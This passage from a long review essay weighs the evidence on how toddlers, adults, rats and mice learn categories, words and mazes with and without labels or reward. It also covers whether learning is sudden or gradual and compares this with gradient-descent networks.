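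LaTourrette and Waxman offer two explanations for why toddlers failed when the names came late. They may be unable to connect a new name to creatures they have already seen, or seeing a run of unnamed creatures first might make it harder for them to learn from the names that follow.

Their 2022 paper reports two further studies with 74 more toddlers. In the first, 24 children saw the six creatures mixed with three unrelated objects, and again only the first two creatures had names. The children spent 58% of their looking time on the creature from the new category. Their average preference was about two thirds of a standard deviation above an even split (an effect size of 0.67). The extra objects had no noticeable effect, which is encouraging because a child at home sees nearly eight kinds of object at any moment. However, the preference was 66% in one version of the task and only 52% in the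 other, which used different creatures. The researchers had not expected this difference.

In the second study, 50 toddlers had to learn two categories at once. They saw six creatures from each category, two of them named. Toddlers looked at the newcomers 60% of the time when the named creatures came first, but 52% when they came last, which is too close to half to count as learning. The effect size for the difference between the two orders was 0.74. Boredom probably doesn't explain the difference, because toddlers looked at the named creatures for about 2.4 seconds on average when they came last and 2.5 when they came first.

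The evidence for an effect of order is moderate. The difference in the second study was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but a moment-by-moment comparison of where the toddlers looked showed no reliable difference between the two orders. The same researchers also ran both experiments with late names, using similar creatures.

These experiments also don't test the effect of years of unlabelled experience. In the late condition, a toddler saw four unnamed members of a category for three seconds each, or 12 seconds in total, before hearing its name. A child may watch dogs for a year before learning the word "dog", and separate experiments are needed to test the effect of such long exposure.

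Even in the laboratory, infants can sometimes learn a category before they learn its name. *Lexical Acquisition Through Category Matching* describes experiments in which 12-month-olds saw objects from two new categories, either in a procedure designed to teach them the categories or in one that made the categories hard to learn. They then heard a name for just one member of each category. Infants who had been able to form the categories extended the names to members they had never seen.

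This is close to the simple picture of context first and label afterwards, and the infants were a year younger than LaTourrette and Waxman's toddlers. The results most likely differ because the training procedure gave the infants a category before they heard the names, whereas the toddlers saw varied creatures for twelve seconds and did not form one. The tests also differed, since one measured whether children had formed a category and the other measured whether they applied a name to new objects. If this explanation is right, a late label works when learners have already formed a category from earlier experience, and otherwise an early label helps.

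Older children also change their categories in response to unlabelled examples. According to LaTourrette and Waxman's review, children and adults seem to form a first idea of a category from labelled examples and then adjust it to fit the unlabelled ones. Unlabelled examples may help most when the categories are ambiguous but the relevant features are easy to notice.

### Children and networks on the same task

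In their comparison of children with an image-recognition network, described earlier, Qiu and Leong also varied how easy the pairs of objects were to compare. Each pair contained either two members of the category or, in a mixed pair, one member and one non-member. The objects in an easy mixed pair differed only in the feature that defined the category, while those in a hard mixed pair differed in other ways too. The table gives the average accuracy when one pair had names and when all six did.

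| Defining feature and type of pairs | Children, 1 named | Children, 6 named | Network, 1 named | Network, 6 named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, easy | 100% | 96% | 53% | 80% |
| Shape, hard | 79% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Pattern, easy | 100% | 100% | 68% | 90% |
| Pattern, hard | 81% | 82% | 72% | 93% |
| Size, easy | 69% | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| Size, hard | 56% | 48% | 100% | 100% |

Children needed only one named pair when the category depended on shape or pattern and the pairs were easy to compare. They had much more trouble with size, and even six names were not enough when the pairs were hard to compare. Size was easiest for the network and shape was hardest. Whether the children or the network needed fewer labels therefore depended on the feature, as one would expect if each learner picks out some features more easily than others.

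The experiment had no group that saw only one named pair, so it doesn't establish that the children learnt the rest from the unnamed pairs. The children may have worked out the rule from the first name, because children tend to assume that a new word refers to things of the same shape. They could then have ignored the other five pairs.

The individual percentages are also uncertain. With 24 children, six categories each and 18 combinations of feature, pair type and number of names, each of the children's percentages is based on only about eight scores. As Qiu and Leong describe it, a child's score was the number of category members correctly chosen out of six, so a child who chose all 12 test pictures would have scored 100%. The network's score also counted mistakes on non-members.

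When three pairs had names, children did better if more of the labels covered two members, as in "These are both modis", than if they singled out one object as the only modi. With one named pair, the results hinted at the opposite pattern, but this could easily be chance. If the finding holds up, a label's value depends on which objects it compares as well as on how many labels the child has already heard.

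### Fast mapping and forgetting

The classic evidence that children can learn a word from one label comes from Carey and Bartlett (1978). An adult used an unfamiliar colour word in a request to three- and four-year-olds: "Bring me the chromium tray, not the red one." The contrast with red let the children work out which tray the adult meant. Psychologists use the term "fast mapping" for this quick first link between a word and its meaning.

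Children can use many kinds of clue to link a word to its meaning. Spiegel and Halberda (2011), in *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2 year olds*, list pointing, the direction of a speaker's gaze, a contrast like the one with the red tray, and the presence of only one object. They also cite evidence that two-year-olds can learn as much about a new word from an indirect clue as from an adult who names the object directly. This affects how labels should be counted, because a parent who asks for "the chromium one" has provided a label without appearing to teach.

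Earlier experience clearly helps children use such clues. A child who already knows "red" can use it to rule out one of the trays, and a child who sees a cup, a ball and an unfamiliar gadget can guess that a new word refers to the gadget. But much of this help comes from words the child has already learnt, so fast mapping is poor evidence that unlabelled experience explains how quickly children learn new words.

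Carey and Bartlett's study is also weak evidence of lasting knowledge. Qiu and Leong cite it for the claim that infants still know a word a week after hearing it once. The children in the study were well past infancy, and many of them remembered only part of the meaning, for example that "chromium" was a colour but not exactly which one. They also didn't need to remember the word to choose the right tray, because the instruction contained the clue.

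In *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, Horst and Samuelson (2008) separated understanding a new word from remembering it. Two-year-olds were very good at picking out the unfamiliar object when they heard an unfamiliar name, but five minutes later they had forgotten most of the names they had seemed to learn. They remembered some of the names when the experimenter also held up the object and named it directly. Indirect clues may therefore be enough for a child to understand a word at the time, while remembering it takes more direct teaching or more repetition.

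The same caution applies to experiments that test categories seconds after the last example. Twomey and Westermann (2018) doubt that the brief training in an earlier experiment was enough for 12-month-olds to remember a new word for long, and suggest that the experiment may have measured only short-term memory. In their own study of ten-month-olds, they asked parents to play with two new toys at home for a week, naming only one of them. The infants therefore heard the name many times, though it was the only new word they had to learn.

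## Does experience without a task make later learning faster?

The toddlers who heard names late had seen the unnamed creatures for only a few seconds. To test context-building over a longer time, researchers give one group hours or weeks of experience without labels or reward, while a second group gets either no such experience or irrelevant experience. They count how many labelled or rewarded trials each group needs to learn the same task. The clearest tests use rodents, because experimenters can control most of what a caged animal experiences.

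### Rats that know a maze before there is food in it

Hugh Blodgett published the classic experiment in 1929. He ran hungry rats through a maze with six choice points, one trial a day, and counted their wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, a second only from day 7, and a third only from day 3. Rats that found no food in the maze ate later in their home cages. Errors in the second and third groups hardly fell until food appeared in the maze, then dropped steeply over the next day or so. Blodgett called this latent learning, because the rats had learnt something that showed only when they had a use for it.

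Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a longer maze of 14 units. One group of rats always found food, one never did, and one first found it on day 11. By day 12, the late-fed rats did as well as the always-fed rats, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. By then the always-fed rats had eaten in the maze on 11 trials and the late-fed rats on one, so ten trials without food had helped about as much as ten with it.

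Psychologists who explained all learning by reward objected that the unfed rats had been rewarded too, since an experimenter took them out of the maze after each run and they may have been glad to leave. These rats did improve somewhat before they got any food, which fits the objection. Clark Hull, the best-known theorist of this school, later adjusted his theory so that even a tiny reward could build a habit, while a larger one made the animal perform it more vigorously. On that account, small rewards had already taught the rats the route, and the food on day 11 made them run it faster.

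Philip Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, preferred another explanation, "elicitation theory", in which an animal learns whatever response a situation regularly draws out of it. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks. He complained that they still presented the maze experiments as proof that learning needs no reward, and treated Tolman's idea of a mental map as the only possible explanation.

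Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt came closer to removing the reward. They let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explore a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other. The researchers then made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first trial, the hungry rats tended to choose the food side and the thirsty rats the water side. But in an experiment the pair published in 1946, the rats were thirsty during training, and they came across food in one arm and drank in the other. When these rats were later hungry, they still ran to the side where they had drunk.

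What an animal learns without reward may depend on what it wants at the time. The students in Rogers and colleagues' experiment attended to a line's angle and missed the gap in the circles' sizes, perhaps for a similar reason. A child who watches dogs for a year will learn something about them, but perhaps not the feature that a later task requires.

### Mice that have already seen the corridors

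Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, looked for effects of unrewarded experience in both the brain and behaviour. Their mice ran on a floating ball, with their heads held still, through virtual corridors four metres long. Photographs of natural textures covered the walls, such as leaves in one corridor and circles in another. A sound played at a random point in each corridor. Thirsty mice in the trained group could then get water, but only in one of the two corridors. After about two weeks, they licked in anticipation much more in the rewarded corridor than in the other.

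An unrewarded group ran through the same corridors for similar periods and heard the same sounds, but was not thirsty and never got water there. A control group ran through corridors with plain striped gratings on the walls.

Before and after this experience, the researchers recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at once across the visual areas of the brain. For each neuron, they measured how differently it responded to the two corridors:

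d′ = (mean response in corridor 1 − mean response in corridor 2) ÷ (average of the two standard deviations).

A neuron counted as selective if its d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction. This threshold is low. If responses follow bell curves, a guess about the corridor based on one moment's response from a single neuron at the threshold would be correct only about 56% of the time. But a brain can combine signals from thousands of these neurons, so having more of them could make the corridors much easier to tell apart.

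In both the trained and the unrewarded mice, many more neurons became selective in a group of areas towards the middle of the brain, which the researchers call the medial region. This did not happen in the mice that had seen gratings, so running through virtual corridors was not enough to cause it. The share of selective neurons in the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, changed little in any group.

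The unrewarded mice also learnt finer distinctions. The researchers introduced a second leaf corridor, made from a different part of the same photograph, which never gave water. Trained mice licked there too at first, but stopped after more training. In mice that had never seen the corridors, the brain responded similarly to both leaf patterns. After exposure, the responses were more distinct in both trained and unrewarded mice, even though the unrewarded mice gained nothing by telling the patterns apart.

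Only the mice trained with rewards developed neurons, in areas towards the front of the visual cortex, whose activity built up in the rewarded corridor and dropped when the water came. The activity began to rise seconds before the first lick. In the second leaf corridor, it was higher on trials when the mouse licked than when it did not, and it faded once the mouse had learnt that no water would come. Zhong and colleagues interpret this activity as a prediction of reward.

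Neuroscientists had usually attributed changes like those in the medial region to training, because they accompany better performance. According to Janelia Research Campus' *Zoning out could be beneficial* (2025), the team struggled to explain the changes in trained mice before it asked "whether the task itself was even necessary". The task seems to have been mostly unnecessary for the changes in this part of the brain. But some of the comparisons involved only four trained mice and nine unrewarded ones, too few to rule out a modest extra effect of reward.

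The researchers then tested whether this experience speeds up learning, using 23 new mice and a simpler task. Eleven mice first ran for ten days, without reward, through the corridors they would later have to tell apart. Seven ran through corridors with gratings instead, and five had no such exposure. All 23 then trained for five days. They received water automatically on the first day and had to lick for it from the second day on.

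The mice that already knew the textures distinguished the corridors better than the unexposed mice on each of the first two days (p ≈ 0.005 on both). One mouse that knew the textures began the first day of active training by licking everywhere, but stopped licking in the wrong corridor after about ten trials. The advantage was borderline on the third day, and by the fifth day all three groups were doing well.

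The comparison with the mice that had seen gratings is more informative, because they were also used to the screens and moving corridors, but the evidence from it is weaker. The mice that knew the textures did better only on the second day (p = 0.035), and the researchers didn't correct for making the comparison on five days. On the first day, the mice that had seen gratings also outperformed the unexposed mice, so part of the head start probably came from general familiarity with the setting rather than from knowing the textures.

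Of the animal experiments, this one comes closest to exposure without a task or feedback. Running had the same result in both corridors, so even if mice enjoy it, they could not have learned from it which corridor would later have water. Ten days of exposure gave the mice a lead of about two days in rewarded training, so they needed fewer rewarded trials but more experience in total.

### New facts that fit an old schema

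A schema is an organised body of knowledge that new facts can fit into. In *Schemas and memory consolidation*, Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007) tested whether rats could form a schema and then use it to learn from a single trial.

The rats had to learn where to find six flavours of food in a square arena 1.6 metres wide. In each trial, a rat tasted one flavour, such as banana, in a box at the edge, then had to find which of six sand-filled holes contained more of it. Each session had one trial per flavour, and sessions were two days apart. The rats chose the right hole more often than chance from about the tenth session, and took about a month to learn all six locations.

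In session 21, the researchers replaced two of the pairs with new flavours in new places close to the old ones. Each rat had one trial with each new flavour. A day later, in a test without food, the rats dug mainly in the correct new place. When tested on the original pairs in session 2, they had still dug at random. Knowing the arena's layout had reduced the number of trials they needed from several to one.

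The new memories also soon stopped depending on the hippocampus. The hippocampus stores new memories fast, but the cortex was usually thought to take weeks before it could hold them on its own. Two days after the single trial with the new flavours, the researchers destroyed about 90% of the hippocampus in ten rats. These rats still remembered both the old and the new places, though they could not learn any further pairs. In another experiment, rats that had the operation three hours after the trial lost the new memories. The cortex evidently became able to hold the new memories without the hippocampus between three hours and two days after the trial.

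Other researchers proposed that the cortex had stored the new pairs from the start, and that the early operation only interrupted the processes that stabilise a memory within cortical cells. The team rejected this explanation in *Does assimilation into schemas involve systems or cellular consolidation* (2008) and described experiments that could settle the question. Under either explanation, the cortex held a lasting memory of a single trial within two days.

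The rats took about as long to learn a second arena, with new flavours and new places in a different room, as they had taken to learn the first, which suggests that they had not simply become good at this sort of task. Tse and colleagues also trained nine rats in two rooms over the same period. In one room, each flavour stayed in the same place. In the other, the flavours and places were equally familiar, but the researchers changed the pairings every two sessions, so the rats could not form a stable schema. The rats then had one trial with each of two new pairs in each room, and later one trial with each of two more. A day after each trial, they remembered the new places only in the room where the old pairs had stayed constant.

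This is the strongest evidence in animals that organised knowledge lets a learner get a lot from one example. However, the rats worked for food on every trial during their month of training, and finding it confirmed the right answer, so this is not evidence for learning without feedback.

### Why slow learning can become fast

The result was hard to reconcile with a theory that James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995. They argued that the brain needs two learning systems. The cortex has to learn in small steps, because a network that quickly learns something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. The hippocampus learns quickly and then repeats its memories to the cortex, mixed with older ones, so that the cortex can absorb them gradually. If the theory is right, the cortex should not be able to absorb a new pairing of flavour and place in two days.

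In 2013, McClelland took the kind of small network he had used in 1995, trained by gradient descent on facts about plants and animals, and taught it new facts. The network quickly learned facts that fitted its earlier training, with little disruption to what it had already learned. When it learned conflicting facts at the same speed, they overwrote earlier learning, as the theory had predicted. He concluded that learning in the cortex is not always slow and that its speed depends on prior knowledge.

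Two connections are enough to show why. Suppose a network links an animal to an internal "bird" unit with strength a, and links that unit to the answer "can fly" with strength b. The output is a × b, and for a bird that flies it should be 1. Gradient descent changes the two strengths as follows:

change in a = step size × b × error

change in b = step size × a × error.

Each connection learns at a speed that depends on the strength of the other. In an untrained network, a and b are both weak, say 0.01, and neither can change much until the other has grown. With a step size of 0.1, the output takes 48 repetitions to pass 0.5. If the network has already learnt from robins and sparrows that birds fly, b is 1. For a new bird, a still starts at 0.01, but the output passes 0.5 after only 6 repetitions with the same step size and learning rule.

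Learning a fact that conflicts with existing knowledge can also change the network's output for other cases. Suppose the network already classes the penguin as a bird, so that a and b are both 1, but the correct output is 0. Five corrections reduce the output for the penguin to 0.47. They also reduce b to 0.69, and because robins use the same connection, the output for a robin falls from 1 to 0.69.

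This example is much simpler than McClelland's simulations, and it still takes six repetitions rather than one. The hippocampus might supply the other repetitions by replaying the trial in the hours afterwards, which would also explain why the rats lost their new memories when they had the operation three hours later. In any case, a network that learns in small steps can learn some things quickly. Its speed depends partly on whether earlier training has built the connections required for the new fact.

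### Context has to be in use at the right moment

John Bransford and Marcia Johnson showed in 1972 how much people's understanding depends on knowledge they already have. They read deliberately obscure passages to people. One was about a man serenading a woman in a high window through a loudspeaker held up by balloons, but it never made the scene clear. Another gave instructions for washing clothes without mentioning clothes. Some people saw a picture of the balloon scene, or heard the topic of the washing passage, before they listened. Others got this help afterwards or not at all. The table shows the average number of ideas each group recalled.

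| When people got the context | Balloon passage (14 ideas) | Washing passage (18 ideas) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Afterwards | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Beforehand | 8.0 | 5.8 |

Context given beforehand roughly doubled recall, while context given afterwards had no effect. People who heard the balloon passage twice without the picture recalled 3.8 ideas, so repetition hardly helped either.

The experiment doesn't show how people acquire context without a task. The listeners knew that they would have to remember the passage, and the experimenters supplied the picture or topic. But all the listeners had years of experience with laundry, and it was of little use to those who didn't know that the passage was about laundry. The words "washing clothes" worked much like a label, and, like the names that LaTourrette and Waxman gave their creatures, they helped only when they came first. Experience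 may therefore be necessary for fast learning but not sufficient, because something also has to bring the right part of it to mind while the new example is present.

### What people pick up while doing something else

Laboratory experiments rarely show adults anything without giving them a task, so experiments on people use tasks unrelated to what they might learn. In *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks*, Peck, Lu and Rissman (2026) showed each person a stream of 1,600 pictures of objects over about 44 minutes. Each picture had a small "×" or "+" on it, and the only task was to report which. Participants weren't told that the objects came in pairs or that the pairs kept changing. Within a run of 50 pairs, a particular object might always precede a lamp, and in the next 50 it might precede a shoe.

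Afterwards, people saw three pairs from one of the two arrangements, followed by the first object of another pair, and chose which of two objects should come next. They did better than chance, even when the wrong option was the object's partner in the other arrangement. They must therefore have learnt both sets of pairs and used the preceding objects to work out which set applied. Most showed no explicit awareness that there were pairs. Fifty people did the experiment without any sign of the changes, and another 50 saw a black or white border that marked the current arrangement. The border made almost no difference to accuracy for the changing pairs (estimated effect 0.4 percentage points, 95% interval −4.1 to 4.6).

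The exposure was nearly free of any relevant task, but each object always had the same mark on it, so someone who could predict the next object could also answer sooner. The learning was not especially quick either. People saw each changing pair about 80 times in each arrangement, assuming all the pairs were equally common. Peck and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict the next object from the same amount of exposure. With suitable starting weights, the networks also learnt both sets of pairs, so people don't clearly need less data than networks on this task.

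More lifelike scenes give a similar result. Liu, Sarker and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room*, replaced household objects in computer-generated homes with invented ones. For instance, an invented object might appear wherever a microwave would normally be. Participants watched 40 short clips of these objects in their surroundings, then 40 more in which they had to work out which object was hidden by a black box.

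People who watched without labels or feedback did better than chance but were far from perfect. Those who were given the objects' names during training did only slightly better overall. Labels helped with one of the three sets of rules the researchers used for placing objects, but with another, people did better without them. A group tested in the laboratory practiced longer than the 160 online participants, in a more structured order, and scored 9.7 percentage points higher.

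These results are weak evidence that labels add little to what people learn by watching. An object's name doesn't indicate where the object belongs, so there was no strong reason to expect names to help. The small differences are also less certain than the reported tests suggest, because those tests have 1,998 degrees of freedom, far more than 160 independent participants could provide. After each clip, participants answered whether they had seen a particular object, so they were not watching idly, but the question directed their attention to the object rather than to where it belonged.

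Some experiments described as incidental contain something very close to a label. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, Houser, Resnick and Zeithamova (2024) asked students to memorise which scene went with each of eight cartoon animals. Four scenes were forests and four were mountains, and the animals formed two matching categories, but the students were not told this. After seeing each pair 25 times, they could guess the habitat of new animals about as well as a group that had learnt the categories with feedback. The students had not been trying to learn categories, but the scenes were labels under the definition used here, because each one showed which category its animal belonged to.

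In *Memory for incidentally learned categories evolves in the post-learning interval* (Gabay, Karni and colleagues, 2023), people pressed a key to show where a target had appeared on a screen. Before each target they heard sounds from one of four unfamiliar categories, which they ignored or half-noticed. Each category predicted one of the four target positions. When the researchers broke this link, people who had learnt the categories should have slowed down.

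In one version, people heard five different sounds from the same category before each target, and breaking the link slowed them by about 37 milliseconds on the first day. In another, people heard one sound five times, and breaking the link made no detectable difference on the first day but slowed them by about 22 milliseconds on the second. Ten days after the start, both groups could sort new sounds into the categories. A control group that had a three-hour break instead of a night showed no such gain. The target's position acted as a label here, but experiments without labels may also miss learning that would show the next day if they test people immediately after exposure.

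In 2022, Layla Unger and Vladimir Sloutsky tested whether exposure made a later task quicker for people to learn, as Zhong and colleagues did with mice. The four experiments above did not measure this. In five experiments with 438 adults, people first came across members of unfamiliar categories incidentally, without any teaching about the categories, and then received a short period of explicit teaching. Those who had seen the category members beforehand learnt more readily from the teaching, even when they had shown no robust knowledge of the categories at the end of the exposure. The rats similarly seemed to have learnt little until there was food in the maze.

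Exposure helped later learning only when the categories had a rich structure, with many features that tended to occur together. Feathers, beaks and wings occur together in birds, for example, and someone who has noticed this needs little help to learn the word "bird". When members of a category had little in common apart from the feature that defined it, exposure did not help people learn it later. This fits the earlier point that a child may not learn to pick out uncles or poisonous berries just by looking.

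## Is human learning sudden?

Performance can jump even when learning has been gradual. Tolman and Honzik's rats made far fewer errors within a day of first finding food in the maze, but they had picked up the route over the previous ten days, without food. Learning can also be fast while performance improves slowly. In *Rapid emergence of latent knowledge in the sensory cortex drives learning*, Drieu and colleagues (2025) trained mice to lick after one sound and not after another. Occasional test trials without reward showed that the mice had learned the difference within a few dozen trials, though they took much longer to act on it consistently in ordinary trials.

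To find out whether people learn suddenly, we need to know whether their performance jumps and whether their knowledge jumps at the same time.

### Smooth averages of sudden learners

In 1956, the psychologist William Estes warned that a group's average learning curve can look nothing like its members' curves. Suppose ten people are guessing between two answers, and a different person discovers the rule on each of ten trials. Each person jumps from 50% to 100% correct, but the group's average rises steadily, from 55% after one trial to 60% after two and 100% after ten.

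Sometimes the average can't distinguish sudden from gradual learning at all. If everyone who hasn't yet found the rule has a one in five chance of finding it on each trial, the average accuracy after n trials is

1 − 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ,

or 60% after one trial, 84% after five and 95% after ten. A group of gradual learners who each remove a fifth of their remaining error on every trial has exactly the same average. The difference shows only in individual records. Sudden learners stay at 50% until they find the rule, while gradual learners improve before their last mistake.

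Averaging also changes the shape of gradual curves. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) shows that the average of exponential curves, which approach their limit at a constant proportional rate, tends to look like a power function, whose proportional rate falls over time.

According to the review *Slow or sudden*, psychologists before Estes argued over whether an individual animal learns by trial and error or by testing hypotheses, but the dispute faded when most researchers began to average over groups. Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam revived it in 2004. They examined individual records from pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice in several standard procedures, including mazes and conditioned eyeblinks. Most animals changed abruptly, often in a step-like way, from hardly responding to responding at nearly their final rate. The familiar smooth curve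 came from averaging animals that had started to respond at different times.

*Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* similarly reports that most of the bees that ever responded did so after one pairing of a signal with a reward, although the average curve suggested that they needed at least three. However, a bee either extends its proboscis or doesn't, so its record has to jump even if the probability of a response rises gradually.

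A threshold can have the same effect. Suppose an association starts at zero and gains 5% of the remaining distance to 1 on each trial, and an animal responds only once it exceeds 0.5. The association reaches 0.49 after 13 trials and 0.51 after 14, so the animal does not respond for 13 trials and then responds every time. Gallistel and his co-authors pointed out that if this explanation is correct, behaviour reveals almost none of the gradual growth underneath.

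Justin Harris fitted curves to the responses of individual rats learning to approach a food dispenser. Their responses often began late but increased fairly gradually. A model in which an association grows gradually and produces responses once it passes a threshold fitted the data as well as the more flexible curve that Gallistel's team had proposed.

People also differ in how suddenly they learn. *Associative learning via eyeblink conditioning differs by age from infancy to adulthood* tested people from the age of 12 months to adulthood and found that the most common pattern was little or no learning, while other groups learnt steeply or almost at once. *Behavioral Repertoire Influences the Rate and Nature of Learning in Climbing*, a small study, found that four people became more fluent continuously, two or three did so suddenly and one did not improve.

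### Finding a rule

The best evidence for sudden learning in people comes from tasks with a simple rule. In the 1960s, Gordon Bower and Tom Trabasso had students sort cards with figures that varied in features such as colour, shape and size. Only one feature determined the correct answer, which the students saw after each guess. Bower and Trabasso proposed that a student tries one feature at a time, keeps it while it works and picks another after a mistake. If so, accuracy should stay at 50% until the student picks the right feature, then jump to 100%.

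*Component Learning in the Four-Category Concept Problem* (Trabasso and Bower, 1964) reports that several studies found sudden learning in individuals, although the averages still looked gradual. In one group of 40 students, accuracy was 55% in the first five trials, 75% in trials 21–25 and 94% in trials 46–50.

Another 40 students had to use two features to sort cards into four categories. Their average accuracy was close to the product of the accuracies of two groups that each learned half the problem. In the fifth set of trials, for example, those groups scored 75% and 85%, which gives 64%, and the students with the whole problem scored 66.5%. These students seem to have solved the two halves as separate problems. A student who has solved one half is right half the time, so individual accuracy would go from 25% to 50% to 100%. Learning a skill with dozens of parts could look gradual even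 in one person's record, although the person learned each part suddenly.

Students' performance could stay flat while they were gradually learning, so Bower and Trabasso also swapped the correct answers before students had solved the problem. A student who had been slowly learning to connect red with one category would then have to unlearn that connection. But students whose answers were swapped made about as many mistakes before solving the problem as students whose answers stayed the same, so they had not partly learnt the original answer by the time of the swap.

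They had learnt something, though, as Trabasso and Bower (1966) found in *Presolution Dimensional Shifts in Concept Identification*. The two researchers had at first assumed that students completely forget each failed guess. To test this, the experimenter called every second mistake "correct" and changed the rule to match the student's answer, switching the relevant feature between the figure's shape and the position of a dot. A student with no memory of earlier guesses should have found this as easy as a problem in which both features were correct throughout. But students made an average of 6.75 acknowledged mistakes, compared with 4.14 when both features were correct.

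Trabasso and Bower concluded that students compare each card they get wrong with the one before it, rule out features that don't fit both, and eventually forget which ones they have ruled out. A student who has ruled out the dot is at a disadvantage when the dot becomes relevant. So while their accuracy was flat, the students were learning which features to ignore.

The pattern is less consistent outside these experiments. *A fundamental property of all-or-none models* reports substantial support for sudden learning across seven experiments with children, adults and rats, but accuracy in some of them was not constant before the last error. In *Concept formation by kindergarten children in a card sorting task*, sudden learning did not describe the children's results well, because correct answers tended to become more common towards the end.

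### Can the jump be an illusion?

Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, reanalysed two experiments in which adults sorted striped patches or rectangles by a rule. They used a backward learning curve, which lines people up by when they master a task instead of when they start. Trials came in blocks of six, and mastery meant the start of a long run of blocks with at least 83% correct. Nearly all of the improvement took place between one block and the next. Average accuracy rose from 56% before mastery to 97% after it in one experiment, and from 55% to 96% in the other.

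The method itself can create jumps. If someone's true accuracy is always 90%, the block just before mastery still contains at most four correct answers out of six (67%), because five (83%) would have made it part of the run. The curve then appears to jump from 67% or less to about 90%, although the person has learnt nothing new. Smith and Ell simulated 676 kinds of learner and found that this effect was negligible for scores like those in the experiments, so people really had improved by about 40 percentage points within a few trials.

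Smith and Ell then tested two well-known models of how people learn categories. ALCOVE compares each new item with remembered examples and adjusts its weights by gradient descent. They tried 8,960 combinations of settings and found only small real jumps. With the settings that best fitted people's data, ALCOVE was already above 90% accuracy just before it reached the criterion. COVIS tests explicit rules but adjusts the boundary between categories gradually, and it also failed to jump in 23,040 combinations of settings.

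Smith and Ell concluded that "humans descend no gradient in rule-based tasks". Their results are evidence against these two models with the usual settings, but their conclusion applies to every form of gradient descent, and some networks trained by gradient descent improve abruptly.

### Mice in a labyrinth

A maze lets researchers look for jumps in a more natural task, with no trials and no trainer. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected each mouse's home cage to a dark labyrinth with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. Ten thirsty mice could drink from a spout at one dead end. The direct route from the entrance required six correct decisions, each among three options. The mice learnt it after about ten rewards, whereas mice usually need thousands of trials to learn a laboratory task with two choices.

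Some mice improved abruptly. One found the water spout after 75 seconds in the maze, and at 1,380 seconds its rate of rewards rose fivefold. At 2,070 seconds it began making long, direct trips to the water from distant parts of the maze about five times as often as before. At least five of the ten mice showed sudden changes like these, while the others improved more gradually.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe these changes as moments of apparent insight, but they could time them only to within about 200 seconds. A mouse makes roughly 2,000 decisions an hour, or more than 100 in 200 seconds, so a change spread over a few dozen decisions would have looked just as sudden. The first mouse had already made over 1,100 decisions when it began its long direct trips, which gave it plenty of experience from which to learn the layout gradually.

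*Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães et al., 2026) supports that interpretation. Mice learnt a complicated route through a three-dimensional labyrinth within a few rewards, and computer modelling suggested that much of the learning took place before the first reward. Mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus could do the same, though they started more slowly because they explored less efficiently. A mouse may therefore improve suddenly when it first uses a map it has been building for some time, and this doesn't seem to require the brain areas that people usually associate with insight.

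### One guess or many?

A child who hears "ball" while looking at a ball, a dog and a shoe can't tell which one the word means. Psychologists disagree about what the child learns from the scene. On one account, the child remembers all three possibilities and gradually gathers evidence for each. On the other, the child picks one, checks it the next time the word comes up, and guesses again if it is wrong.

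The first method needs fewer examples if memory is perfect. Suppose the next scene contains a ball, a cup and a hat. After two scenes, someone who remembers all the earlier possibilities knows that the word means "ball". Someone who remembers only one guess has a one in three chance of being right the first time and, if that fails, another one in three chance the second time. Their chance of having guessed correctly after two scenes is therefore 1 − (2/3)² ≈ 56%.

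Linda Smith and Chen Yu (2008) found that infants of 12 and 14 months can use information from several scenes to learn which object a word refers to. In each scene, the infants saw two unfamiliar objects and heard two new words, with nothing to indicate which word went with which object. Each of the six words always occurred with its own object, while the other object in the scene varied. After 30 scenes of four seconds each, the infants looked longer at the correct object when they heard a word. This seems to favour the view that infants gather evidence across scenes, but infants who each stored one guess per word could also have done better than chance.

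In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation* (Medina and colleagues, 2011), adults watched 40-second videos of parents talking to their infants in everyday life. The sound was off except for a beep or nonsense word in place of one word, which the adults tried to guess. About 90% of the scenes gave them little help, and 7% were highly informative. When people saw several scenes for the same word, they appeared to keep a single guess until something contradicted it, and to remember neither the alternatives nor the details of earlier scenes.

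If these proportions hold for children, a child who hears "shoe" 100 times may get only about seven clear labels, and could learn the word suddenly from one of them. But children have some advantages over the adults in this study, because they can touch the objects and they know what they were looking at just before the parent spoke.

Trueswell and colleagues (2013) then tested directly whether people remember the alternatives. Adults heard made-up words for familiar objects and clicked on the object they thought each word meant. When a word came up again, they did better than chance if their previous guess for it had been right, but no better than chance if it had been wrong, even though the correct object had been on the screen the last time. By contrast, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that someone who recognises that one scene is ambiguous should keep several meanings open.

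With five objects in each scene, a learner who makes a single guess and never forgets a confirmed guess is right 20% of the time at first, 36% after two scenes and 67% after five. These percentages rise gradually because they are averages over many words or people, though each learner goes from not knowing a given word to knowing it in a single step.

Yurovsky and Frank (2014), in *An Integrative Account of Constraints on Cross-Situational Learning*, argue that people learning a word both remember a single guess and keep some track of the alternatives. In their experiments, people remembered their own guess best but also retained something about the objects they hadn't chosen, especially when there were few objects and little time had passed. On this account, the two sides differ mainly over how much attention and memory people have to spare. The same learning process can therefore make a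 word familiar gradually when there are few objects and suddenly when there are many.

### A vocabulary spurt without a new way of learning

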